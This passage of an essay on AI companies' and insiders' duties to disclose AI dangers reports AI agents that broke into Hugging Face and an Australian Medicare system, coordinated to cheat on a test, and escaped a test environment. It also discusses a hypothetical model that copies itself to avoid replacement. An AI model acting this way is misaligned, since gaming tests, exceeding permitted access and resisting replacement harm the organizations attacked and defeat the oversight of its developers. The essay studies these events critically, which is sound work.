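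The explanation has some merit. A search through billions of records will produce many false alarms, and an agency that receives a vague warning has to spend time investigating it. But OpenAI had already acted on Kwon's lesson in July, three weeks before it logged the Medicare breach, when it told Hugging Face within a day and published preliminary findings. The Hugging Face case was more urgent, since the attack was recent and the agents behind it were still active inside OpenAI's network on July 19. Hugging Face had also already announced the attack and was investigating, while nobody in Australia had noticed anything. Two cases can't establish that a company discloses faster when the victim is about to find out, but we would expect that of a self-interested company.

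Kwon gave a different reason why OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, but that in retrospect they should have contacted ministers. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

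The Australian government caused some of the delay. Services Australia took until September 15 to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after OpenAI's email. Anthony Albanese told the public at a press conference in New York on September 24, two weeks after the email. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The government may have had a good reason to wait, such as finishing repairs, but its delay kept the public uninformed for those two weeks. Telling the affected organization is therefore a poor substitute for telling the people it serves.

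The government's first account was also somewhat too reassuring. Marles told reporters that the agent's visits to other Australian sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal". But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

On September 16, between the email and the prime minister's announcement, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the Medicare breach was not among them. Under the framework, cases that affect an outside party go on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI says it will publish a first notice as soon as possible. The delay has a security rationale, since disclosing a flaw before its owner can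 fix it would help criminals. But it also means that the public hears last about the incidents that affect other people most directly. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing the date it learned of each case, so that readers could later see how long the Slow Track had taken.

The company has since become faster. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Real-time alarms help the company detect incidents sooner, but how quickly it discloses them depends on what people do after the alarm, as the on-call staff showed in June.

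### Outside reviewers

Almost everything known about when OpenAI noticed its agents' behavior comes from OpenAI. But the company did ask METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that study dangerous AI behavior, to examine the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their 91-page report came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. They found that about 1,200 agents running in separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents had cooperated for days to cheat on the test.

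The reviewers examined only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes this limit. The missed warnings came before July 7, and the alarm, the discovery and the announcement came after July 13, so the review covered the week in which the agents misbehaved but not the weeks that would show how quickly people at OpenAI noticed and spoke up. The security company CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI, alongside OpenAI's lawyers.

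OpenAI could also remove material from the review before publication. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. That assurance is some evidence because their reputations depend on it. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Airlines can't stop that agency from examining maintenance records from the month before a crash.

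METR has similarly asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Many may have been trivial, but with so many, a list made from headlines would probably be badly incomplete.

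### Incidents nobody has reported

The table includes only incidents that somebody disclosed. It can't show what share of incidents companies disclose, because nobody outside the companies knows the total. It also makes companies look faster to disclose incidents than they are. If ten breaches happened in June 2026, and companies announced five after one month and the other five after a year, someone counting in December would find five breaches with an average delay of one month. The true average, six and a half months, would be visible only the following June. If companies never announced the second five, the count would never include them.

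The table also doesn't show which company is most dangerous. OpenAI may have more known incidents because its agents are less well controlled, or because it has looked harder than anyone else. It told the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialized chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for misbehavior. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* adds that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government systems and found none. That is better evidence than no statement at all, but outsiders can't check how thorough the search was or compare it with OpenAI's.

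There is some evidence about the incidents that remain hidden. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Services Australia missed the intrusion for twelve weeks, even though its security center operates around the clock. A dental practice or a small-town council would be even less likely to notice. Hugging Face caught its intruders during a large, noisy attack that spread across its systems, but the only sign of a quiet attack may be in the developer's own records.

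Telling the victim may not be enough. OpenAI's technical report refers to one of the affected services only as "Organization 1", and customers of the 100 or so organizations that OpenAI has contacted depend on those organizations to tell them. Some organizations will say nothing, whether for good reasons or out of embarrassment.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting. On November 10, Albanese announced that Australia would introduce it, with heavy fines, in a law planned for next year. A regulator would still learn of a quiet breach only if the company searched its own records and the employees who found something were willing to report it.

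## How a public right becomes a duty of individual researchers

OpenAI should have told Services Australia about the Medicare breach sooner, as Kwon admitted. It is less obvious that the employee who wrote up the breach should have emailed the Australian government without permission while OpenAI was still checking the facts. Step 5 of the argument applies to both the company and the employee, because it places the duty on whoever holds the information.

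### What an employee owes when her company owes something

When one person has a claim, someone else has a matching duty, as the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913. If a bank has overcharged a customer by $500, the customer has a claim to the money and the bank has a duty to repay it. The teller who notices the mistake doesn't owe the customer $500, and she may not take it out of the till. But she does have a smaller duty of her own not to tell him that his account is correct.

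The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that every basic right creates duties to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from anyone who would, and to aid those who lose it anyway. The right to physical security, for example, requires everyone to refrain from assaulting me, the police to stop people who try, and a hospital to treat me if the police fail. For Shue, the duty to aid extends to people who suffer because those with the main responsibility neglected the first two duties, so it serves as a back-up.

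The duty to avoid depriving people of information about AI forbids hiding or falsifying it. The duty to protect falls mainly on governments, which can make companies publish test results and punish them for lying. The duty to aid requires supplying the information that companies and governments have failed to supply. Shue didn't list information about hazards as a basic right, so a defender of step 5 has to argue that people need this information to be secure. That is true of a woman who lives near a chlorine tank, but more doubtful for a farmer in Bolivia who can do very little about a model trained in San Francisco.

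Defenders of a back-up duty must also explain why it falls on one engineer in particular. Onora O'Neill objects to rights to goods and services because, until institutions assign the work of providing them, nobody can tell who has violated those rights. Millions of people could in principle help inform the public, but only a few know how a particular model behaved in a particular test. Their knowledge gives them a duty that others don't have, just as a doctor on a plane has a duty to a passenger with chest pains that the lawyer in the next seat doesn't have.

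When several people know about a danger, each can hope that somebody else will speak. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that every engineer on a team would benefit from the truth coming out, and that speaking would do each of them half as much harm as that benefit is worth. If two engineers know, then in the standard solution each keeps quiet half the time, so the chance that neither speaks is 25%. If twenty know, each keeps quiet about 96% of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to 48%. Real colleagues are less calculating and can talk to each other, but the risk that everyone will wait for someone else is still a reason to assign the duty in advance, for example to whoever signs off on a test.

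The engineer has usually promised to keep her employer's secrets, and most of that promise is binding, because without it competitors would get designs that were expensive to develop. But if a company has no right to hide a test result from the public, it can't gain that right by having its staff promise secrecy. The engineer may be wrong about what the company is entitled to hide, which is one reason for her to go to an official before a journalist.

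### Five duties, from the easiest to justify to the hardest

An insider might have any of these duties:

1. not to deceive the public about the danger
2. not to sign away the freedom to speak about it
3. to answer truthfully when asked
4. to report the danger to officials
5. to warn the public

The duty not to deceive follows from the public's claim alone. One person can fulfill it toward eight billion people at once, so nobody has to assign it. An engineer has this duty even if she is unsure whether a model is dangerous or doubts that honesty will change anything. She may lose her job for refusing to write that a model passed a test it failed, but a salary is a poor excuse for lying about whether a product could kill people. The duty also forbids her to leave an alarming result out of a reassuring summary.

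Whether it is wrong for a researcher to sign away the freedom to speak depends on the agreement. If she promises not to reveal a model's design, she withholds little that the public needs. But a lifelong promise never to criticize the company may stop her from carrying out a back-up duty to speak, and she makes that promise before she knows whether she will have the duty. Similarly, a lifeguard who agrees never to enter the water hasn't let anybody drown, but she has made herself unable to rescue someone who is drowning. The researcher has a duty to refuse such an agreement only if she might one day be among the few people able to speak and refusing would not require too great a sacrifice. An immigrant whose visa depends on the job has a better excuse for signing than a millionaire does.

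Declining to answer a question isn't lying, so an engineer at a party can say that she doesn't discuss her work. But she owes a real answer to people who ask on the public's behalf, such as a judge, an inspector, a legislative committee or an outside reviewer the company has invited in. The duty to answer therefore depends on who is asking. It hardly depends on the effect of the answer, since the person who asked will decide what to do with it.

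Reporting and warning require much more. In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George set out conditions for whistleblowing in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought an engineer may go public if the product threatens serious and considerable harm, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the company's internal channels, up to the board. She *must* go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong reason to believe publicity will prevent the harm. In later versions, the chance of success also has to be worth the risk she takes. De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no obligation to go public.

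De George's conditions, read strictly, would excuse nearly every AI insider from a duty to speak out, because nobody can document that a future model will cause a catastrophe. But an engineer can document that a model failed a test and that the company told people otherwise. De George's standard of evidence therefore suits facts about existing systems much better than forecasts. The standard could also be looser for reports to officials, who can investigate quietly and drop the matter if the engineer is mistaken, whereas a false or dangerous detail is very hard to withdraw once it is public.

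The requirement that a warning be likely to succeed assumes that warnings are meant to prevent harm. If respect for people's judgment gives them a right to the truth, a warning that changes nothing still gives them something they were owed. That makes such a warning worthwhile, but it seems a weak reason to demand that someone end her career to give it.

Even when the stakes are catastrophic, whether an engineer has a duty to warn the public depends partly on how much she would have to sacrifice. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and an engineer has a 1 in 20 chance of stopping its release by going public. On average, going public would save five lives. If that obliged her to give up $2 million, it would be hard to explain why everyone with $2 million isn't obliged to spend it on malaria nets, which would save about 400 lives at a common estimate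 of $5,000 each. Hardly anyone accepts that duty. A strict duty to warn at great personal sacrifice therefore needs support from something besides the public's right to know and the number of lives, such as the engineer's own part in building the model.

### An engineer and a failed test

Suppose an engineer tests whether a new model will try to copy itself to an outside server when it learns that the company plans to replace it. The model tries in 12 of 200 runs. The company has publicly promised not to release a model that does this. Three weeks later, it announces the release and says the model passed all its safety tests.

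If her manager asks her to write that announcement, she has to refuse. If outside reviewers ask whether any test went badly, she has to say yes. If she resigns and the company offers her six months' pay for a promise never to criticize it, she should decline unless she badly needs the money. She has these duties even if she doesn't know how dangerous the model is.

Before she accuses anyone, she needs to find out what happened in those three weeks. Perhaps a colleague retrained the model and repeated the test, and the model made no attempt in 200 runs. This would be good news but not proof that it had stopped, since a model that makes an attempt in 1.5% of runs would still make none in 200 runs about one time in twenty. She could reasonably ask the company to publish both results and, if it did, leave the matter there.

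Suppose instead that nobody repeated the test and her manager tells her to forget about it. She should report it to the board or through an anonymous channel. If that fails, she has a strong case for going to California's attorney general, because the state forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and she has the records to show that this one was false. Reporting then looks like a duty, because few other people know, the evidence is good, and an official who receives it can act on it.

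If the state does nothing and millions of people are using the model, she may certainly go public. On De George's account she probably doesn't have to, because she still can't be confident that anyone would withdraw the model. On any account, what she would lose also matters. She could disclose only that the model tried to copy itself in 6% of test runs and that the company told the public it had passed, without explaining how the test worked or how to build the model. If the company had made no claim about its tests, she would have no false impression to correct, and the case for going beyond officials would be weaker.

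### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), the open letter that Saunders later gave to the Senate. They wrote that as long as governments don't oversee AI companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". This is a back-up argument like Shue's. But the signatories asked only for a right to warn, which would leave an engineer free to keep quiet, and never wrote that insiders have a duty to warn.

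They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop punishing critics by taking away equity they have already earned. They also wanted companies to support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They accepted that once an adequate process of this kind exists, employees should use it first, and should be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation only if it fails. Until such a process exists, employees should stay free to go to the public.

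De George expects an employee to exhaust whatever channels the company has, while the signatories expected her to use only adequate ones. The signatories' version is fairer to someone whose only channel is the manager who buried the test. But it also leaves her to judge whether a channel is adequate, and she may judge badly if she is angry.

The list of signatories is some evidence of fear. Four of the thirteen worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory who gave his name while working at a frontier developer.

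Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, had already risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he would not agree to a lifelong ban on disparaging the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the case. Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that coverage, so he accepted a risk that most people would think too great for a duty to require.

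### Speaking from inside and on the way out

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and fairly junior, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report published by KSL. He told the public what his colleagues believed but published no test results. A New York Times article in the Irish Times quotes one Anthropic employee's message in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public".

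Coxon could hardly have met De George's standard of evidence, because no document can prove a fear. Hubinger, a more senior colleague, supplied the missing evidence by publicly confirming that Anthropic's staff held this fear. Even so, news outlets disagreed about Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. CNN put it at under 10%, while the New York Times and Axios put it at over 10%.

Coxon would also have failed the test of likely success. As a junior researcher, he had no good reason to expect his resignation to start a global debate, or Amodei to call for slower AI development within four days. His resignation probably contributed to that call, although executives had other reasons to worry, including the attack on Hugging Face. Insiders are evidently bad at predicting what a warning will do, so a duty that depends on such predictions would excuse some of them from giving very effective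 warnings.

Other insiders spoke out without leaving their companies. Hubinger worked at Anthropic when he wrote his reply, and the company responded to the controversy by saying that it had always been transparent about AI's risks. Nanda was still a researcher at Google DeepMind when he recorded one of this year's From Inside video testimonies. In July nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down. Signing together is a sensible answer to the volunteer's dilemma, since a company can't easily dismiss 1,400 people. Open letters suit shared opinions, but if only three people have seen a test result, one of them still has to reveal it.

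### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had begun investigating after The Information reported on September 1 that its new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, security staff suspected a leak to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

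OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its decision to fire them had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. In the statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but it gave no details.

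All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that led the review. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had permission and removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and she says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told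 the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and Anthropic's recent agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access" also excludes model architectures. But the secret here overlaps with what the public would want to know. If a new design makes it harder for people to monitor a model's reasoning, legislators should be told about that effect, though they don't need the engineering details. OpenAI could have reduced suspicion by letting an independent reviewer examine its evidence against the three and publish a conclusion.

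The dismissals can discourage others even if OpenAI's account is true. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers wrote to the company's oversight groups that communications about the case had chilled a culture of open disagreement. Korbak said that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but his request for clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors is reasonable. Answering an invited reviewer's questions is one of the easier duties to justify, but an employee who can't tell which answers might get her fired will probably give fewer of them.

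This was OpenAI's second well-known dispute over sharing information with outsiders. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document.

### A lifelong ban on criticism

Google DeepMind's staff in London complained this autumn about the kind of agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign. On October 21, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing the company for life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, who had also quit over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it contained no exception for legally protected disclosures and that he had formally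 complained about it in September without result.

Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. One employee told the Washington Post, "The public wants to know and deserves to know," according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said Google had dropped the lifelong part from new employees' terms. Existing contracts are unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A promise not to enforce a clause gives less protection than deleting it, since a later executive could change the policy.

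The clause may never have been enforceable against a genuine warning. British law voids any part of a worker's contract that would prevent a protected disclosure, which includes information about dangers to health and safety. One DeepMind employee thought its purpose must therefore be "to basically intimidate people". The clause also banned criticism of Google but not discussion of AI in general. In September, while still at DeepMind, Kirsch wrote publicly that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Saying that Google had ignored a failed test would have been riskier for him and more useful to the public.

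### How many stay quiet

These cases involve people who became known because they spoke or because an employer dismissed them, so they don't show how many insiders keep their worries to themselves. In October, a survey of AI workers by a firm called Movchan Agency seemed to provide the answer. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of respondents had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once.

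The headline "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety" claims more than the survey question can support. The question asked about "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so it would count a programmer who kept quiet after thinking that a sales slide overstated a chatbot's accuracy. It would also count anyone who had kept quiet even once, as most people in any office probably have. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping websites. Without a sample size and a description of how Movchan found its respondents, nobody can apply the 82% to the staff of frontier developers.

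Of those who had stayed silent, 42% did so because they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% because they feared losing equity. If these are shares of the 82% who stayed silent, about a third of everyone surveyed had kept quiet because they feared a blacklist. In the same survey, 72% of respondents supported a pause in developing AI capabilities, compared with 48% of American adults in the Politico poll. Either people who work on AI are much more worried than the public, or the survey attracted worried people.

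AIWI, which studies how AI staff raise concerns, is running an anonymous survey open only to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It plans to verify that respondents work at these companies. That design suits the question much better, though people who distrust their employers may also distrust a survey.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ in which dangers an employee may report and whom she may tell.

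| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What an employee may report | Whom she may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Pending in Congress | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to address a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, federal officials, Congress |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Managers with power to act, the state attorney general, federal officials |
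| Labor law (New York) | In force | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | In force, and applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of EU law | Employers, authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| Employment Rights Act (UK) | In force | Crimes, legal breaches, or dangers to health and safety | Employers, regulators and, under stricter conditions, others |

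Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone broke the law. This leaves a large gap for AI, where many dangers involve no lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and told a government agency beforehand. It is unclear whether she would have been protected. The federal law that protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees.

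The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend that standard to AI companies. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe what they report, and give them six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It offers no financial reward, unlike the SEC's program for people who report securities fraud.

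Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending on November 5. He and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this route has the best chance, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still arguing in late November over what to add to the final version. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again.

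California's law protects reports about a catastrophic risk only if more than fifty people could die or suffer serious injury, or the damage could exceed $1 billion. Its special protections also cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who overheard that a model had failed a test would have to rely on more general laws. However, the law does include much of what the 2024 signatories wanted. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on their response.

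Anthropic's employees gained another protection when its shares began trading. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud to supervisors or federal officials. It could protect an engineer who reported a suspicion that Anthropic had misled investors about a failed test.

European law goes further on public warnings. The EU directive protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believe the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. This is fairly close to the sequence in the 2024 letter. The directive protects only people who report breaches of EU law, so it would cover a failure to report a serious incident under the AI Act but not a danger the Act doesn't address. It may also offer little help to an engineer who works in San Francisco.

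The American laws aimed at AI protect reports to officials and managers, but not warnings to the press. They probably wouldn't protect the leak to Greenblatt that OpenAI alleges either, since Greenblatt worked for a nonprofit. They might protect Balesni's internal discussions, because he says he raised his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. If a court accepted this as a report of catastrophic risk under California's law and found that it had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

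That rule matters because employers nearly always have another explanation. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her situation can prove retaliation.

Legal protection also changes what insiders owe the public, because the harm they would suffer for speaking is one of the best excuses for silence. An engineer who can report a failed test to the attorney general and keep her job has much less excuse than one who would lose her income and her shares. If Congress passed Grassley's bill, more AI researchers could safely report to officials, and it would be harder for them to claim that they had no duty to do so.

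## Reasons for withholding information about AI dangers

An engineer who could speak without risking her job might still have good reasons to keep quiet. Some of what she knows could help a criminal more than anyone else. She has probably promised confidentiality, and she may be wrong about how serious the danger is. AI companies can give the same reasons, honestly or as excuses.

### Information that helps attackers

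*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One example in AI is a transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more contagious. Bostrom calls this kind of risk a data hazard because the details themselves enable the harm. The public doesn't need the transcript. A legislator deciding whether to require safeguards needs to know only that biologists found the model's instructions accurate in, say, 30 of 40 attempts.

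The usual reply to the objection is that a developer can reveal that a danger exists without revealing how to produce it, as Saunders did with OpenAI's access controls. This works most of the time, but sometimes the danger's existence is the valuable secret. Before Hiroshima, a government considering an atomic bomb had to worry that the project would fail, and afterward it knew that a bomb could work. Similarly, if a developer announced that its model had broken into a particular brand of pump controller, hackers would know where to look.

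Even a warning about something widely known can direct attention to it. Many countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Japan inferred from this that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and so developed its own. They add that American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological program. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations from a paragraph about known hazards, because each citation makes the technical details a little easier to find.

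Taken to its limit, this reasoning would forbid any public discussion of biological weapons, even of how to stop them. A disclosure should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers already know. Repeating that AI might help terrorists make a pathogen adds little, because the idea has been public for years, but naming a pathogen that nobody had considered could add a great deal. Lewis and his co-authors compare such facts to pieces of a puzzle, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish. Engineers may not know which pieces other people already have, so they have good reason to ask a specialist.

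The harm from publishing also depends on who is likely to attack. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and skilled, because they probably know it already. But if they are many and unskilled, it could get them past a step they would never have managed alone.

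Revealing a danger without its details makes the claim hard to check. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon, but this limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their tests indicated that existing antitoxins did neutralize the toxin. A developer that says its model is too dangerous to describe could be mistaken in the same way. The best remedy is to give the details to vetted people, such as independent biologists and the makers of vulnerable software, and the conclusion to the public.

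Clumsy attempts to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls "rather dull", and it became a bestseller. Before running a dangerous test, a company should therefore decide what it will publish, while there are no results to suppress.

Much of the information the public needs isn't hazardous in any of these ways. No terrorist could use the fact that a model lies to its supervisors, or that a company restarted its tests after agents took control of a server. Test questions are an exception. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test, and published questions may end up in the data used to train later models, which could then pass the test without being safe. Developers have good reason to keep the questions secret and publish the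 results.

### Promises and trade secrets

A promise of confidentiality would be worthless if people broke it whenever they thought doing so would be useful. But suppose a plumber promises a landlord not to discuss what he sees in the landlord's buildings, then finds a boiler leaking carbon monoxide into the apartment upstairs. He must warn the tenants, because they never agreed to the secrecy and his agreement with the landlord can't cancel what he owes them. He must still keep his promise about other things, such as the unpaid bills he saw on the landlord's desk.

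Courts have reached a similar conclusion about psychotherapists, whose patients need confidentiality more than any AI company does. In 1969 a student in Berkeley told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking a confidence.

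The danger in *Tarasoff* was unusually specific. An engineer who fears that some future model will cause a catastrophe is more like a therapist whose patient seems angry at the world. American law protects government whistleblowers who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", which is also a reasonable moral standard. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. An engineer could meet the standard by disclosing a failed test that a company lied about, but not by reporting a general feeling of dread.

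A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* worried that dangerous patients would stop confiding in therapists and go untreated. The best argument employers could make is similar. If bad results keep reaching the newspapers, managers may tell engineers to write less down, invite fewer outside reviewers or run fewer alarming tests. This is a real drawback of leaks, but a law requiring the tests would reduce it, since companies could no longer protect themselves by not testing. It is also a much stronger reason not to leak ordinary disagreements, which employees should usually keep inside the company, than not to give rare warnings about grave dangers.

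Trade secrets seldom prevent a warning, because a company can usually tell the public what its model does without telling competitors how it was built. When the public wants information that would also help competitors, the rule for chemical inventories is a good guide. It lets a factory withhold a chemical's name but not the amount on site.

### Mistaken warnings

Suppose ten people at a company know a fact that would do more harm than good if it became public. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has a 5% chance of misjudging the fact and publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty people, the chance rises to 92%.

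*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group can act too often when any member can act alone. In its model, each person's estimate of how much good an action would do is the true value plus a random error. Even if nobody is selfish and the average estimate is accurate, the group acts too often because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value wins the auction and pays too much.

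One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each chose to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. They may have been right about secrecy, but readers could have debated nuclear policy without learning how the bomb worked.

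The simplest remedy is for each person to demand a margin of safety. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, but someone in a group of four should act only if the benefits seem to exceed the harms by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve and our ten people all adopt that margin, the chance that somebody wrongly publishes falls from 40% to about 4%. The margin does little harm when publishing would be right. If the fact were as beneficial as we supposed it was harmful, each person would still have about a three in four chance of publishing it, and at least one of the ten almost certainly would. This assumes that nobody keeps quiet out of fear or because they expect a colleague to speak.

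Consultation helps even more. If each of the ten first had to persuade one colleague who judged independently and had the same 5% chance of error, the chance of a wrong publication would be at most 2.5%. Colleagues who work for the same company and hold its stock tend to make the same mistakes, so the most useful person to consult often works elsewhere. OpenAI's dismissals are also harmful for this reason, because employees who are afraid to talk to outside reviewers lose the best check on their own judgment.

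Staged disclosure combines these remedies. The engineer goes first to her company, then to an official, and then tells the public that the danger exists. She releases the technical details last, or never. At each stage, someone new can catch any mistake she has made before she does anything irreversible. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to catch such problems. Similarly, an engineer who reports to an attorney general can rely on an investigation to catch her mistakes.

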